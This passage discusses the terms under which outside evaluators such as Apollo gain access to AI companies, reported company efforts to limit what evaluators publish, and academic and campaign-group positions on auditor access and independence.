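Apollo's terms show what an evaluator can get by negotiating. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are close to those in the Heron example, except that OpenAI chose Apollo and agreed the questions with it.

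Other negotiations have been harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One idea discussed was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

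The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how restrictive a company's terms can be. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Academics broadly agree that outsiders need more access, but differ on how to distribute it. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with deep access inside companies and many outside auditors with greater independence but less access. They suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. Longpre and colleagues care most about who chooses the researchers. They want universities, government bodies or nonprofits to approve researchers, as the University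 of Michigan did for research using Meta's social media data.

Campaign groups have pushed more for independence than for a specific right of access. In a statement that Longpre and colleagues quote, the Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other organisations wrote that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". The Future of Life Institute, for which Uuk commented on the Commission's draft rules, has focused on official examinations. Industry groups would probably resist a wider right, since CCIA Europe was already uneasy about the few experts the Commission appoints.
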